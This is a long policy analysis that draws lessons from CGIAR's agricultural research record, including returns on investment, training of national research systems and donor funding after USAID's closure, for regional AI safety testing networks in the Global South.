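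Dividing the credit according to spending gives the centres too little, because much of the national money went to livestock, forestry and other work unrelated to these nine studies. The ancestry of the varieties also shows that the centres contributed more than their budgets would suggest. Still, the familiar ten-to-one ratio is best understood as the return on the joint work of centres and countries. A donor has little reason to expect ten dollars back for each dollar given to a centre whose national partners are too weak to test and adapt what it produces.

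Gollin and colleagues studied whole economies. High-yielding varieties became available at different times for different crops, from the mid-1960s for rice and wheat to the 1980s or later for most beans and root crops. In 90 developing countries, the researchers compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with those of crops in the same country that did not yet have them. Bad weather or a new tractor subsidy would affect both groups, so the comparison mostly removes their effects. They then weighted the gains by what each country had grown before the Green Revolution and tested whether countries with more to gain became richer.

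They found that the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the varieties had arrived ten years later, income per person in developing countries would have been 17% lower in 2010. That loss is much larger than the value of the extra grain, partly because higher yields allowed workers to leave farming for more productive jobs, and partly because families had fewer children. The finding on yields is stronger than the one on incomes, because many countries that relied on rice and wheat were in Asia, and some of their economies may have grown quickly for other reasons.

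A ten-year delay is also a more believable counterfactual than no Green Revolution, which Gollin and colleagues call somewhat implausible. Alston and colleagues had criticised a 2019 draft of the paper that put the gain in 2010 alone at $14 trillion. They thought it credited seeds with gains from fertilizer, water and machinery, and credited the international centres with gains that belonged to national programmes. Gollin and colleagues revised the paper substantially before publication, but their method still measures the effect of the varieties without separating the centres' contribution from the countries'.

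CGIAR's *New report*, a summary of a 2024 study, gives a more recent estimate of the same general kind. It states that by 2020 farmers were growing crops based on CGIAR technology on at least 221 million hectares, with gains worth $47 billion a year. Long-standing supporters of the centres repeat these figures in a Crawford Fund report but concede that the gains "cannot be wholly attributed to the centers' work". None of the estimates supports a precise figure for CGIAR alone. But the estimated annual benefits are so much larger than annual research costs that the joint investment very probably paid off, even if the studies exaggerate greatly.

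### Africa and the environment

In the 1970s and 1980s, plant breeding added about 1% a year to agricultural growth in Asia but only a quarter as much in sub-Saharan Africa. African research and extension budgets were at least as large as Asian ones relative to the value of farm output, so low spending does not explain the gap.

Evenson and Gollin blame a shortcut that national and international programmes took in Africa in the 1960s and 1970s. The programmes released varieties from Asia and Latin America instead of starting the slower work of breeding from local plants. Farmers adopted few of these varieties, except for wheat. More suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, after breeders had done research specifically for Africa. In the United States, hybrid maize had likewise reached Alabama about 20 years after Iowa, because Alabama's farmers had to wait for someone to breed plants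 for their conditions.

The delay was longer partly because breeders had very little research to draw on for Africa's main crops, such as cassava, sorghum and millet, but decades of it for rice and wheat. The choice of priorities also played a part, since even a centre located in the region can apparently work on the wrong problems. Curry and Lorek's introduction summarises research by Harro Maat on the West African rice centre, which until the 1990s concentrated on farming areas that colonial governments had chosen to serve European commercial interests.

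Evenson and Gollin concluded in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, their later summary of the research, that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Consumers generally gained from cheaper food. Farmers who had no suitable new variety faced the lower prices that followed from other farmers' success, but their own costs did not fall. CGIAR acknowledges that these farmers may have lost income.

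Environmental critics object that the new varieties encouraged heavy use of fertilizer and irrigation, and displaced traditional crops. The usual reply is that higher yields saved land. In Evenson and Gollin's model, farmers in both rich and poor countries would have ploughed more land without the new varieties. Gollin and colleagues also found in historical data that the Green Revolution tended to reduce the area under agriculture. This is a good answer to the charge that the Green Revolution destroyed forests, but it does not address complaints about polluted water or the loss of local varieties.

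Mantell (2003) quotes Evenson and Gollin's broader defence of the Green Revolution, that it was unclear what alternative could have met the needs of a rapidly growing population with less environmental damage. This is persuasive against anyone who would have preferred no Green Revolution, but weaker against critics who wanted the same seeds with more careful use of water and chemicals.

### Seeds and safety tests

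The economist Daron Acemoglu called for "a Green Revolution for AI" in a 2020 article for Project Syndicate. He argued that a few companies in rich countries and China were building AI to replace workers, which is of little use in countries with plenty of labour, just as seeds bred for a temperate climate are in the tropics. He wanted developing countries to set their own direction, with money and coordination from international organisations. He did not discuss safety testing, but the comparison with crops fits testing better in some ways, because a small organisation can produce a good test without being able to build a model.

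Any number of countries can copy a test set for almost nothing, as they can seed, and the work can be divided in the same way. A central team could write a core set of medical questions for chatbots, with instructions for scoring the answers. Teams in Malawi, India and Brazil could adapt the questions to the way patients there describe their symptoms, run them on the systems that local clinics use, and return the results. The central team would then correct the questions that had failed and send out a better version. The benchmarks that the Global South Network plans for several languages could work this way.

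Africa's experience with crops is a warning about how to adapt such tests. Translating an English test set into Chichewa is fast and cheap, as releasing Asian rice in Africa was, but the translated test covers only the dangers its English-speaking writers thought of. It would probably omit the Malawian phrase for waters breaking. To find such failures, a network has to pay people to collect local cases from the beginning, and the crop record suggests that this work takes longer than donors expect.

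The comparison is weaker on timing. Evenson and Gollin estimate that each new variety took ten years or more of sustained work, and farmers could then plant it for many seasons. Companies replace AI models within months, so a developer would have withdrawn its model before a trial on CIMMYT's two-year schedule was finished. Regional teams should therefore put most of their effort into tests they can rerun on each new model, and into staff who can revise them. Published tests also become less reliable over time, since a developer may train a model on the questions. Plant breeders have a similar problem with pests that adapt to resistant crops, but they usually have more time to respond.

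Ownership is a more serious difference. A national research station that received a disappointing rice variety could cross it with a local one and release the result. An evaluator who finds a fault in a company's closed model can only report it. Open-weight models are closer to seed, because a local team can modify them. Maize is a more useful precedent for closed models, because private firms sold hybrid seed that farmers had to buy again every year. CIMMYT had to choose between breeding varieties whose seed farmers could save and working with companies on hybrids. In its first two decades it avoided hybrids and worked almost entirely with governments. A regional network faces a similar choice. It could either concentrate on open models, which it can study freely, or negotiate with the companies whose products more people may be using.

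Measurement is the hardest part of CGIAR's success to reproduce. A farmer could see at harvest whether a variety was better, and economists could put a price on the extra grain. AI safety has no equivalent of yield, because a good evaluation may prevent a harm that nobody then observes, and there is no common unit for harms as different as a missed emergency in a clinic and a wrongly refused welfare payment. Nobody can therefore apply the ten-to-one ratio to AI safety, and a network that used it to raise money would be promising a return it could not test.

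CGIAR has tried to spread an improvement that users could not see. In the 1970s CIMMYT began a large programme to breed maize with better protein, and the United Nations Development Programme spent the equivalent of $64 million on it between 1971 and 1984. The breeders made the grain look like ordinary maize so that people would accept it, but this meant that buyers could not tell the difference and would not pay more, so farmers had little reason to grow it. Adoption stayed low even after the breeders had solved many of the technical problems. A hospital may likewise be unable to tell a safer chatbot from a less safe one, which is another reason for buyers to demand test results.

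## Whether international centres strengthened national research systems

CGIAR's returns depended on capable partners in each country's national research system, meaning its public institutes and universities in the field. The international centres strengthened many of these systems, mainly where governments kept funding research posts and running costs. In weaker systems, most often in Africa, the centres trained people whom national institutes could not keep or equip, and later had to train their replacements.

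### How many people the centres trained

Stern, de Vaccaro and Lynam (2006), in *Evaluation and Impact of Training in the CGIAR*, found records of about 13,000 people who received individual training between 1990 and 2004, and about 90,000 who attended group events. The centres spent roughly $380 million on training over those 15 years, and their researchers estimated that training took up a quarter of their working time.

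The smaller number is more useful because the group total includes conferences, field days and meetings for farmers. The World Agroforestry Centre in Kenya recorded about 150 group participants a year up to 2001 and more than 4,000 a year in 2003 and 2004. Some of the increase came from farmers' events that lasted less than two days on average. In 2003 the World Bank used trainee days as one indicator in allocating part of its grant to CGIAR, and Stern and colleagues suspect that this encouraged centres to hold or record more events.

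Longer training became less common at the same time. The share of degree students who spent more than two years at a centre fell from 52% in the early 1990s to 36% in 1999–2004. Donors were moving from general grants to project funding, and a two- or three-year project can't easily pay for a doctorate.

Host countries received a large share of the training places. Colombians made up 47% of the individual trainees at CIAT, the centre in Colombia, and Indians made up the same share at ICRISAT, the dryland-crops centre in India. Training people who live nearby is cheaper, but it made countries without a centre less likely to benefit. Training in some of the poorest countries fell sharply. An AI safety network with a single hub would probably favour its host city in the same way.

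### Where the trainees ended up

The most useful evidence comes from an attempt to find former trainees in Thailand. The evaluators traced 249 of 541 people whom the centres had trained between 1995 and 2000. Of these 249, 148 were still working in the same field for the same organisation, and another 40 had stayed there until they retired or died. Together they made up 75% of the people traced. If everyone the evaluators failed to trace had left, the rate among all 541 would be only 35%, so the true rate is very uncertain.

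Other countries in the evaluation did worse, and their research budgets only partly explain why.

| Country | Research spending as a share of agricultural GDP | Loss of trained staff at the main public institute |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1.40% | Low |
| Malawi | 0.75% | High |
| Ecuador | 0.26% | High |

The success of former trainees can be a misleading measure of a national research system's strength. At Ecuador's national institute, the director general, six of the ten directors and 17 of the 28 programme heads were former CGIAR trainees, yet the institute had high staff turnover and trouble with funding. In Bolivia, 12 of the 18 scientists whom CIAT had trained at one research station were no longer in post.

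In a questionnaire sent to former trainees, 68% of respondents in Asia and the Pacific were consistently positive about what training had done for their institution, compared with 52% in Latin America and 44% in sub-Saharan Africa. Only about one in eight recipients replied, and people who had left the field were harder to reach, so all three figures are probably too high. The regional ranking is more believable because it matches what the evaluators saw on their visits. Trainees were most dissatisfied when they had little chance to use what they had learned. About a fifth mentioned a lack of operating funds, and a similar share a lack of equipment.

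A smaller survey of the centres' research partners found a similar pattern. Around 42% reported a great change in their organisation's links with other institutions, but only 8% reported one in how it allocated its own resources. Even this low figure comes from partners who were presumably among the more enthusiastic, because the centres chose whom to survey and only 6% replied.

### Learning through joint trials

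Training was more likely to last when it came with work to do, which the international nurseries provided. *Would Regional Agricultural Research Organizations Fill the Gap?* (Echeverria, 2026) reports that CIMMYT and IRRI tested wheat and rice in more than 70 countries through these nurseries. Many researchers the evaluators interviewed valued what they learned from joint work more than they valued the formal courses.

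Nobody had released an improved bean variety in Bolivia before CIAT trained researchers there. Eight were released in the 1980s and seven more between 1990 and 2000, some bred from crosses and others selected from existing plants. These releases are stronger evidence than trainees' opinions because they can be verified, but they don't separate the effect of the training from that of the seed CIAT supplied.

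Of 251 former trainees who answered a question about their contacts with the centres, 209 still had professional links with scientists at a centre and 131 had done joint research with one. In Thailand and Vietnam, national institutes took over work that the centres had once done, and their scientists became colleagues who applied for grants alongside the centres. But both countries were growing quickly, and their governments might have built strong institutes anyway. The evaluation didn't compare similar countries with and without CGIAR training, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the centres.

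### Whether centres displaced national institutes

An international centre can also take capacity away from its host country. It pays international salaries, so the senior scientists whom a ministry most needs to keep have good reason to apply. How often they left is hard to establish, because turnover figures combine moves to the centres with moves to other employers. Three-quarters of the Thais whom the evaluators traced had stayed, so such moves can't have been very common among them. Former trainees did not rate a new job abroad as an important result of their training, but those who had found one were the least likely to receive the questionnaire.

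There are also signs that international centres drew funding away from national institutes. CGIAR's total resources grew by 32% between 2000 and 2004, after a decade in which many poorer governments had cut agricultural research under structural adjustment, the spending restraint attached to international loans. Some national institutes had come to see the centres as competitors for grants, and donors may have preferred a centre with reliable accounts to a ministry in difficulty. But the cuts would have weakened national institutes whatever donors did, and the timing alone does not show that the centres received money that would otherwise have gone to ministries.

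The evidence is clearer on how grants affected the work of weak institutes. Stern and colleagues found that where an institute had no firm plan of its own, even a modest project grant could determine what its staff worked on. They asked, for example, what an African institute gives up when it takes on molecular biology because a centre has money for it. Strong institutes could refuse or negotiate such offers, so a grant that added to capacity in Thailand could divert it in Malawi.

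### The centre meant to build national systems

One CGIAR centre, the International Service for National Agricultural Research (ISNAR), had the specific job of strengthening national systems. Founded in 1979 and based in The Hague, it helped countries organise and manage research. In CGIAR's *Restructuring ISNAR* (2003), a review team recommended that it stop being a separate centre. *An Assessment of the Impact of ISNAR*, by Anderson, Anandajayasekeram and colleagues, records that CGIAR's annual meeting approved the plan that year. The office in The Hague closed on 31 March 2004, and ISNAR moved to Addis Ababa as a programme of IFPRI, CGIAR's food policy institute. UIA's directory entry *International Service for National Agricultural Research (ISNAR)* lists its successor as an IFPRI division.

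The review team wanted the work to continue after the closure and to move closer to the African institutes that still needed it. The closure therefore does not prove that donors had given up on national capacity. Part of the team's reasoning was that other organisations now offered similar services, so the need for a separate centre was no longer obvious.

Donors fund CGIAR to produce international public goods, and critics doubted that advice to one country's institute qualified as one. The team replied that a country needs a competent institute to test a new variety and get it to farmers, so the advice makes the variety more useful. The record of rice and wheat supports this. Even so, the team's plan made research on institutions the new programme's primary theme and direct help with managing them the secondary one.

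That order follows from the incentives. A centre can show donors a crop variety that farmers grow in twenty countries, but it gets much less credit for helping one ministry learn to plan its budget. Responding to the training evaluation in 2006, CGIAR's Science Council agreed that strengthening national systems was integral to CGIAR's mission, but thought the centres were generally badly placed to supply all the training that weaker systems needed. Both positions are reasonable, but together they mean that the weakest countries need another source of training.

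### Brazil and Malawi

Brazil built its system mainly with its own money. The federal government founded Embrapa, the national agricultural research corporation, in 1973 and has paid most of its costs since. In its early years Embrapa sent hundreds of researchers abroad for postgraduate degrees, partly with loans from development banks, and they had salaried posts to return to. Much of their work concerned the Cerrado, a savanna whose acid soils had long supported little except cattle. Embrapa's scientists worked out how to treat the soil with lime and phosphate and helped breed soybeans that yield well in the tropics. They used foreign seed and training throughout, but the Brazilian government employed them long enough to finish the work.

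Embrapa started advising African governments on a larger scale in the 2000s and opened an office in Ghana. Its most ambitious venture there was ProSAVANA, which Brazil, Japan and Mozambique agreed in 2009. The programme aimed to apply lessons from the Cerrado in northern Mozambique, which lies at a similar latitude and also has savanna. But the expansion in the Cerrado had relied on large mechanised farms with access to credit, while small farmers were already using much of the land in northern Mozambique. Their organisations feared that investors would take this land and campaigned against the programme, which ended in 2020. Embrapa could test its crop varieties in Mozambique but could not bring the farms, banks and roads that had made them profitable in Brazil. Its earlier history, when the government created posts and then trained people to fill them, is probably easier to copy.

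Malawi's research spending was not obviously low for a developing country. It was 0.75% of agricultural GDP, above the 0.6% that CGIAR's team gave as the average for developing countries, though well below the 2.6% for industrialised ones. But in a small, poor economy, that share pays for few scientists, and such figures often include work that donors fund. HIV/AIDS then killed trained staff, while structural adjustment limited what the government could spend on replacing them.

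Several centres helped Malawi by keeping Bunda College, which trains agricultural scientists, going when the system around it was fragile. However, each centre developed its own methods for spreading its own crop, with little coordination, although a Malawian farm may grow several crops together. A small national staff had to deal with all the programmes. Ravindran makes a similar complaint about AI safety networks. Malawi's experience suggests that the burden of too many initiatives falls most heavily on the countries with the fewest people to handle them.

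Even the stronger systems can lose the expertise they have built. Degree training for Thais and Vietnamese declined after 1995, and a decade later many CGIAR alumni in both countries were close to retirement. Long hiring freezes have caused a similar problem in much of Africa, where experienced staff at research institutes are often close to retirement and too few people are ready to succeed them.

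### Sharing a programme among small countries

If Malawi is too small to support a full research system, it could share one with its neighbours. Agricultural economists use the term "small-country problem" to describe how research systems below a certain size struggle to produce significant results, however well they are run. Echeverria's study describes dozens of regional organisations that have tried to solve this problem. He calls the study a brief desk study and does not evaluate the organisations, so his cases are better for comparing designs than for measuring results.

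The most ambitious attempts were two World Bank programmes in Africa. The West African one began in 2008 with $80 million and gave each country a speciality to research for the whole region. Ghana took roots and tubers, Senegal took dry cereals and Mali took rice. A $120 million programme in East Africa did the same with dairy in Kenya, cassava in Uganda, wheat in Ethiopia and rice in Tanzania. This was a sensible approach for small countries, because each institute could concentrate its few specialists on one subject. Both programmes ended in 2019, when the Bank's funding ended. Laboratories and trained people may well have outlasted them, but the members did not keep the shared programmes going.

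PROCISUR, a cooperative agricultural research programme in southern South America, has run since 1980. The national institutes of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay fund it jointly with an inter-American agricultural agency. The members, including Brazil's Embrapa, have more than 5,000 researchers between them, so Paraguay and Uruguay can draw on much larger neighbours. Similar programmes elsewhere in Latin America have faded or closed, so the design alone does not explain PROCISUR's survival. Having strong members that pay their own share probably matters more.

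Networks built around one crop have also done well. The Pan-African Bean Research Alliance has linked national institutes since 1996 and now includes more than thirty. CIAT provides improved plant material, and seed companies, processors and traders take part. These businesses have their own interest in better beans, which gives the alliance support besides donors. AI safety has no exact equivalent, although a hospital group or telecoms company that needs tests in local languages might have a similar interest.

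Echeverria also warns against letting the regional body grow too large. A small secretariat can coordinate its members' work, but one that runs projects itself needs more staff and may compete with its members for money. He thinks the international centres should count it as a success when regional or national bodies take over leadership of a programme.

### Posts and budgets before courses

The countries that gained most from the centres had places for returning trainees to work. Stern and colleagues wanted centres and national institutes to agree, before a course began, that the candidate would return to a suitable job with enough funding to do it. Some centres were uncomfortable imposing this condition on their partners. The condition would have prevented some waste, but if applied strictly, it would also have excluded the countries that most needed training.

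Training courses need funding for students as well as good teaching, as Egerton College in Kenya shows. CIMMYT and several donors prepared the college thoroughly to take over a course on crop production. Applicants still wanted the course, but enrolment fell because nobody had the money to send them. Time also matters, since the evaluators could trace many of the successful projects back 10 or 15 years to earlier work in the same place, often with the same people.

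A research team can stay together without a secure government budget. Bolivia abolished its national agricultural research institute in 1998, yet PROINPA, a non-profit research foundation there, had low staff turnover, and former CGIAR trainees held most of its senior posts. The international potato centre in Peru had long helped to lead PROINPA and train its staff. This is encouraging for AI safety groups outside government, but PROINPA needed a committed partner and capable local managers, and most of the weaker systems in the evaluation lacked this combination.

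Before training anyone, an AI safety network could apply these lessons by asking a university, regulator or health ministry to commit a salaried post, some funding for computing and an AI system to evaluate. In return, the network could offer training and a place in a joint testing programme. Where a country can't afford a post, two or three neighbouring countries could share a team and agree from the start how much each will pay. This approach would train fewer people than an open course, so the network would look smaller in its first annual report.

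## Who pays, and what happens when donors leave

A salaried post lasts only as long as someone funds it. CGIAR's centres and the AI safety networks in Africa and parts of Asia rely mostly on foreign governments and foundations. In 2025 the US government dismantled its aid agency, USAID, which had been one of CGIAR's leading funders. The centres' accounts since then show what a research network can and can't do when a major donor leaves.

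### CGIAR's funding channels

Donors can support CGIAR through three windows of a trust fund or through bilateral grants. Window 1 is a pooled fund for the whole research portfolio, and CGIAR decides how to divide it. Window 2 is also pooled, but each donor chooses one of 13 programmes, such as plant breeding or climate. Window 3 money goes to a centre that the donor names, usually for a particular project. Bilateral grants go directly from a donor to a centre under a separate contract.

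In a plan its council approved in December 2025, CGIAR (2025) estimated that the two pooled windows would have $221.1 million in 2026, down from a 2025 budget of $344.0 million. Much of this fall came in 2025 itself, when CGIAR expected to spend only $264.4 million. New contributions made up $201.7 million of the 2026 total, but only $104.1 million of that could be used across the whole portfolio. Donors had paid just $30.6 million by the time of the plan. The rest was mostly commitments and pledges, which CGIAR discounted by up to 15% in case they fell through.

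The plan does not give a total for Window 3 and bilateral grants. However, CGIAR takes 2% of donors' money for its central costs and expected to collect $9.7 million from these two channels, which implies a total of about $485 million. Adding the $201.7 million gives roughly $687 million in new donor money, of which about 15% was unrestricted.

This inferred unrestricted share could be too high or too low. If the levy doesn't apply to some grants, the true share is lower. But the levy also raised $9.7 million in 2024, before USAID closed, so the projection for 2026 may be too high, and a smaller total would make the share larger.

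Donors increased their funding in early 2026, mainly through Window 2. *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio* (Milach and Sundstrom, 2026) gives new figures for the money that reaches the research programmes after central costs.

| Pooled money for programmes in 2026 | December 2025 plan | April 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Window 1 (unrestricted) | $84.5 million | $90.2 million |
| Window 2 (earmarked) | $92.5 million | $138.9 million |
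| Total | $176.9 million | $229.1 million |
| Unrestricted share | 48% | 39% |

If Window 3 and bilateral grants stayed at the inferred level, unrestricted money remained close to 15% of donor funding. The increase was also uneven across programmes. Funding for the programme that shares skills and training more than tripled, while funding for sustainable farming was still 26% below its 2025 level.

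CGIAR's rules may encourage donors to earmark money late. While planning a budget, CGIAR uses unrestricted Window 1 money to fill the gaps left by earmarked Window 2 money, so an early gift to one programme can free unrestricted money for another. Once the council has approved the budget, any unexpected Window 2 gift is extra money for the chosen programme, so a donor with a favourite programme does better to wait.

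Donors know that earmarking has drawbacks. CGIAR's *Chair's Summary* (2026) records that in June they stressed that setting priorities requires flexible money and that Window 1 would remain central. But an aid minister can more easily explain a grant for drought-resistant maize than a contribution to a general fund.

### The end of USAID

USAID had been spending about $150 million a year on agricultural science, according to Pulitzer Center's *For the World’s Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (2026). Around a third went to 17 laboratories at American universities, and all but one received stop-work orders in early 2025. The soybean laboratory at the University of Illinois, which was breeding varieties for West African farmers, closed and laid off 30 people. Kansas State University kept its cereals laboratory with a senator's help, but the money now comes one year at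 a time, although crop research takes several seasons.

CIMMYT, a large international maize and wheat centre in Mexico, received $211.2 million in grants in 2024, according to its *Financial statements and Independent auditor’s report* (2025). USAID provided $79.8 million of this and the Gates Foundation provided $42.1 million, both through Window 3. Together, the two donors supplied 58% of the centre's grant revenue.

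Pulitzer Center's *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (2026) puts CIMMYT's loss at about $80 million, roughly 40% of its budget, and notes that other donors were also pulling back. In The Fence Post's *Mexican official pleads with US to fund Borlaug's CIMMYT*, a Mexican official gave the same figure for American money alone and said the cut affected the work of 500 researchers. Bram Govaerts, who runs CIMMYT, put the gap left by the United States at $60 million. The $80 million figure almost exactly matches USAID's 2024 contribution, while Govaerts's figure may exclude money that CIMMYT had kept or replaced.

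Much of this dependence was new. USAID had given CIMMYT only $34.7 million in 2023, about a quarter of its grants that year. The centre passed much of the growth on to collaborating organisations, and its spending on them rose from $29.4 million to $67.2 million. As a result, many organisations with no direct relationship to USAID stood to lose income when the agency closed.

CIMMYT was not badly managed by ordinary standards. It had $43.4 million in undesignated reserves, enough for about ten weeks at its 2024 rate of spending. It held $177 million in cash but owed almost as much in accounts payable. In May 2025 the board approved accounts that set aside $4.5 million for redundancy pay and other costs of the American cuts, and reported no threat to the centre's survival. By January 2026 its leaders were warning that it might not last another year without new funding.

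Other governments could not easily fill the gap. On a visit to India in September 2025, Govaerts asked for more money and warned that crop disease surveillance could collapse by the end of the year (The Week, *As US funding dries up global food research body CIMMYT calls on*, 2025). India's agriculture ministry had given $0.8 million through Window 3 in 2024, and even ten times that amount would have replaced only a tenth of USAID's contribution.

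China showed interest, and Mexican officials said publicly that it might want to move CIMMYT closer to China in return for its support. American officials took notice, and in November 2025 the State Department promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. Three months later, CIMMYT (2026) announced an American award of $40 million but did not say whether it included the earlier promise. The American money replaces about 90% of one year's USAID funding if the two sums are separate, and half if the second includes the first.

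The American ambassador defended the award as a matter of strategic security (quoted in Mexico News Daily, *US invests $40 million in Mexican agricultural research center*). The money pays for wheat and maize breeding that CIMMYT would want to do anyway, so the centre's science may not have changed much. But a centre whose rescue depended on rivalry between two governments will probably find it hard to take large sums from both. An AI safety network would find this even harder, because it would also be testing models from both countries.

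Other centres also had trouble. ICARDA, which works on farming in dry regions, received 27% less pooled money in 2025 than the year before. It made up for this with bilateral agreements worth $40.6 million, but could use only $33.4 million of that because of logistical problems. New project money is a slow substitute for core funding because a centre has to start new work to spend it. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT reports in *Finances* that it has reserves of $38 million, enough for about 86 days.

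CGIAR has a shared stabilisation fund for emergencies of this kind, but the fund was shrinking when it was needed. It held $124.3 million at the start of 2024, and CGIAR expected it to hold $37.5 million by the end of 2025, below its target of about $50 million. Some of the fall was deliberate, since CGIAR also uses the fund to advance money to programmes while it waits for donors to pay, which leaves less to cover the loss of a donor.

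### A network that knew its end date

Researchers in H3Africa (Human Heredity and Health in Africa), by contrast, knew roughly when their money would end. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Britain's Wellcome Trust announced the programme in 2010 and paid for African-led studies of genetics and disease, as well as biobanks, computing and training. NIH used a central fund that supports each programme for at most ten years, and H3Africa's funding ended in 2022.

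Unlike the soybean laboratory in Illinois, H3Africa's teams had enough notice to finish studies, deposit data and apply for other grants. But some of the researchers still depended on NIH, because they won grants from a programme on health data science in Africa that NIH launched in 2021. In May 2025 NIH stopped issuing new foreign subawards, through which American universities pass grant money to partners abroad, until it had designed a new system. This left part of the network exposed, even though H3Africa's ending had been well planned.

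For an AI safety network, a fixed end date is still much better than an open-ended grant that a donor can cancel at any time. A fixed date gives a university or ministry a deadline for taking over posts, although a government that only learns of the deadline in the ninth year is unlikely to have room for them in its budget.

### Who pays for AI safety in the Global South

Britain provides most of the money for AI4D, the programme behind the African Hub on AI Safety and the Asia observatory. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), the British foreign ministry's first annual review of the current phase, values the programme at £63.6 million until March 2029. Britain provides £53.0 million (83%), and Canada's IDRC provides the remaining £10.6 million, or about £2 million a year.

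In February 2025 the British government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 in order to spend more on defence. AI4D is due to continue for two years after that. It received an A+ in its first review, but good performance may not protect it. When Britain last cut aid, in 2021, its main research funding body was left about £120 million short of what it had already promised to overseas projects, and it reduced or ended grants that were under way.

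Aid is falling elsewhere too. SAIFood's *The Future of CGIAR and Public-Private Partnerships* cites an OECD projection of a 9 to 17% drop in aid in 2025, with further cuts expected until 2027. Having many donors protects a network less when several of them cut their budgets at once.

AI4D has changed its main partner before. Its first phase, from 2020 to 2025, was a CAD20 million programme that IDRC ran with Sweden's aid agency. It supported three policy research hubs, three university laboratories and nearly 100 local projects. According to AI4D, USAID also contributed to the second phase and supported the launch of the first Global Index on Responsible AI. Work on the second edition went ahead in 2025 while USAID was closing, which suggests the index did not depend on American money. Canada has since committed CAD16 million to AI4D, and IDRC added CAD1.5 million for computing. These sums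 help, but they are far too small to replace Britain's funding.

Foundations and companies also contribute, though it is hard to tell how much. The AI4D Funders Collaborative, through which donors coordinate their spending, reports more than $100 million in commitments. Its members include the Gates Foundation, Google.org (Google's charitable arm), and the German, Japanese and Swedish governments' aid bodies, but it does not publish each member's share. Meta and Microsoft are not listed as members, although they may fund similar work separately.

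The Collaborative mostly coordinates separate budgets, though joint funds are an option. IDRC reported that four funders, including Google.org, have together invested a little over CAD5 million in one of the Collaborative's joint projects, the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. The money is useful for studying which AI tools work, but it would not pay for a permanent testing institute. A safety network that planned to test Google's models would also need to be careful with Google's contribution. It could accept the money for training or computing and have another funder pay for those tests.

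In 2024 a UN advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills. Governments then asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for options for voluntary financing, and he named a target of $3 billion at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Safety testing could qualify for some of this money, but it would have to compete with ministries' requests for computers for their own services. The proposal also relies on voluntary contributions while aid budgets are falling, so a new network should not count on the money.

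More money would not necessarily build local expertise. Velasco, Adan and colleagues warn in *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) that, with poor coordination and unclear governance, large AI investments could deepen inequality. For example, a government might receive a donated data centre but no budget for staff to run it.

### Six sources of money compared

A regional AI safety network could draw on six main sources of income.

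| Source | Stability | Independence | Feasibility for a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | Low | Moderate, within the donor's topic | High |
| Pooled fund | Moderate | High if most of it is unrestricted | Moderate |
| Endowment | High | High | Low |
| Host-government budget | Good in some countries, poor in others | Low when testing that government's systems | Moderate in large countries, low in small ones |
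| Levy on AI companies | High once it is in law | High if a public body collects it | Low at present |
| Fees for testing | Moderate | Low if the client controls publication | Moderate where buyers must test |

A pooled fund works best when its donors decide separately. If one of ten equal donors leaves, the network loses a tenth of its income and has time to adjust. CGIAR's experience in 2025 shows the limit of this protection, because many of its donors are rich governments that face similar pressures. A pool with Indian, Brazilian and Gulf money would probably be steadier, even if those donors gave less.

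An endowment gives the most freedom but requires a lot of capital. CGIAR's *Final Report Working Group on Innovative Finance Modalities* (2025) estimates that an endowment could generate 2 to 4% a year. At 3%, a network that spends $2 million a year would need about $67 million. CGIAR itself would need $3.3 billion to produce the $100 million its working group used as a target for new core funding.

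Donors will sometimes pay for an endowment, as they have for the Crop Trust, which supports seed banks. By June 2026 it had raised $302.3 million for its fund, according to its *Donors and Funding Status 30 June 2026* (2026). Germany and the United States had supplied more than half. The American contribution of $81.5 million was still in the fund a year after USAID closed, because it had already been paid. But the Trust has existed since 2004 and still needs other income. Withdrawing three per cent of donors' contributions a year would provide about $9 million, while the Trust spent $21 million in 2025.

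Seeds need steady care for centuries, so a permanent fund suits them well. Such a fund is harder to justify for AI safety, because a donor who expects the most important decisions about AI in the next few years has good reason to spend $67 million on research now instead of investing it and using $2 million a year. A fund that the network could spend down over ten years would be a reasonable compromise. At $2 million a year, it would need less than $20 million because the unspent money would earn interest.

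The host government is the most natural long-term funder, as Embrapa's history in Brazil suggests. But governments also own many of the systems worth testing in the region, and a ministry whose welfare software has failed an evaluation might cut the evaluators' budget. An institute could partly protect itself with a multi-year budget set by parliament, or with income from more than one country.

Australian grain growers have long paid a compulsory levy on their sales to fund research, and the government adds to it. The European Union charges the largest online platforms a fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to cover the cost of supervising them. A similar charge on AI companies could fund evaluators, and no company could withdraw its money after a bad result. However, Meta and TikTok challenged the European fee and won in September 2025 because the European Commission had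 used the wrong legal procedure. Brazil or India might have a large enough market to impose such a charge and defend it, but Malawi would have to act with many other countries.

Fees for testing could start sooner. A bank that wants to use a Swahili chatbot may pay for an evaluation, particularly if a regulator or public buyer demands one. But clients choose what to test, and they may prefer to keep the results private, as happened with Eticas' report on the child-welfare model. The network should insist on the right to publish at least a summary, or ask the regulator to choose the tester and set the fee.

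CGIAR has also considered selling what it produces. Its working group proposes a commercial arm to license technologies but acknowledges that revenue has to be balanced against free access. A safety network might manage this balance more easily. It could publish its methods and some sample questions, keep the rest of each test set private so that developers can't train on it, and charge companies to have their models tested. But other countries could not run the full test themselves, so national partners would need free access to it and would have to agree not to release it.

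For most new networks, the practical choice is to start with project grants and some unrestricted money from a pooled fund, then get a growing share of their funding from governments and testing fees. This transition takes years, so a network must also be able to survive losing a donor in the meantime.

### When a small network loses its largest donor

Suppose a network has 20 employees and spends $2 million a year. The figures here are invented, but the largest donor's share and the size of the reserve resemble CIMMYT's.

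| Annual income | | Annual spending | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest donor | $0.8 million | Staff (20 people at $60,000) | $1.2 million |
| Grant for language benchmarks | $0.6 million | Grants to partner teams | $0.4 million |
| Pooled fund | $0.4 million | Computing | $0.2 million |
| Host university | $0.2 million | Travel, rent and administration | $0.2 million |

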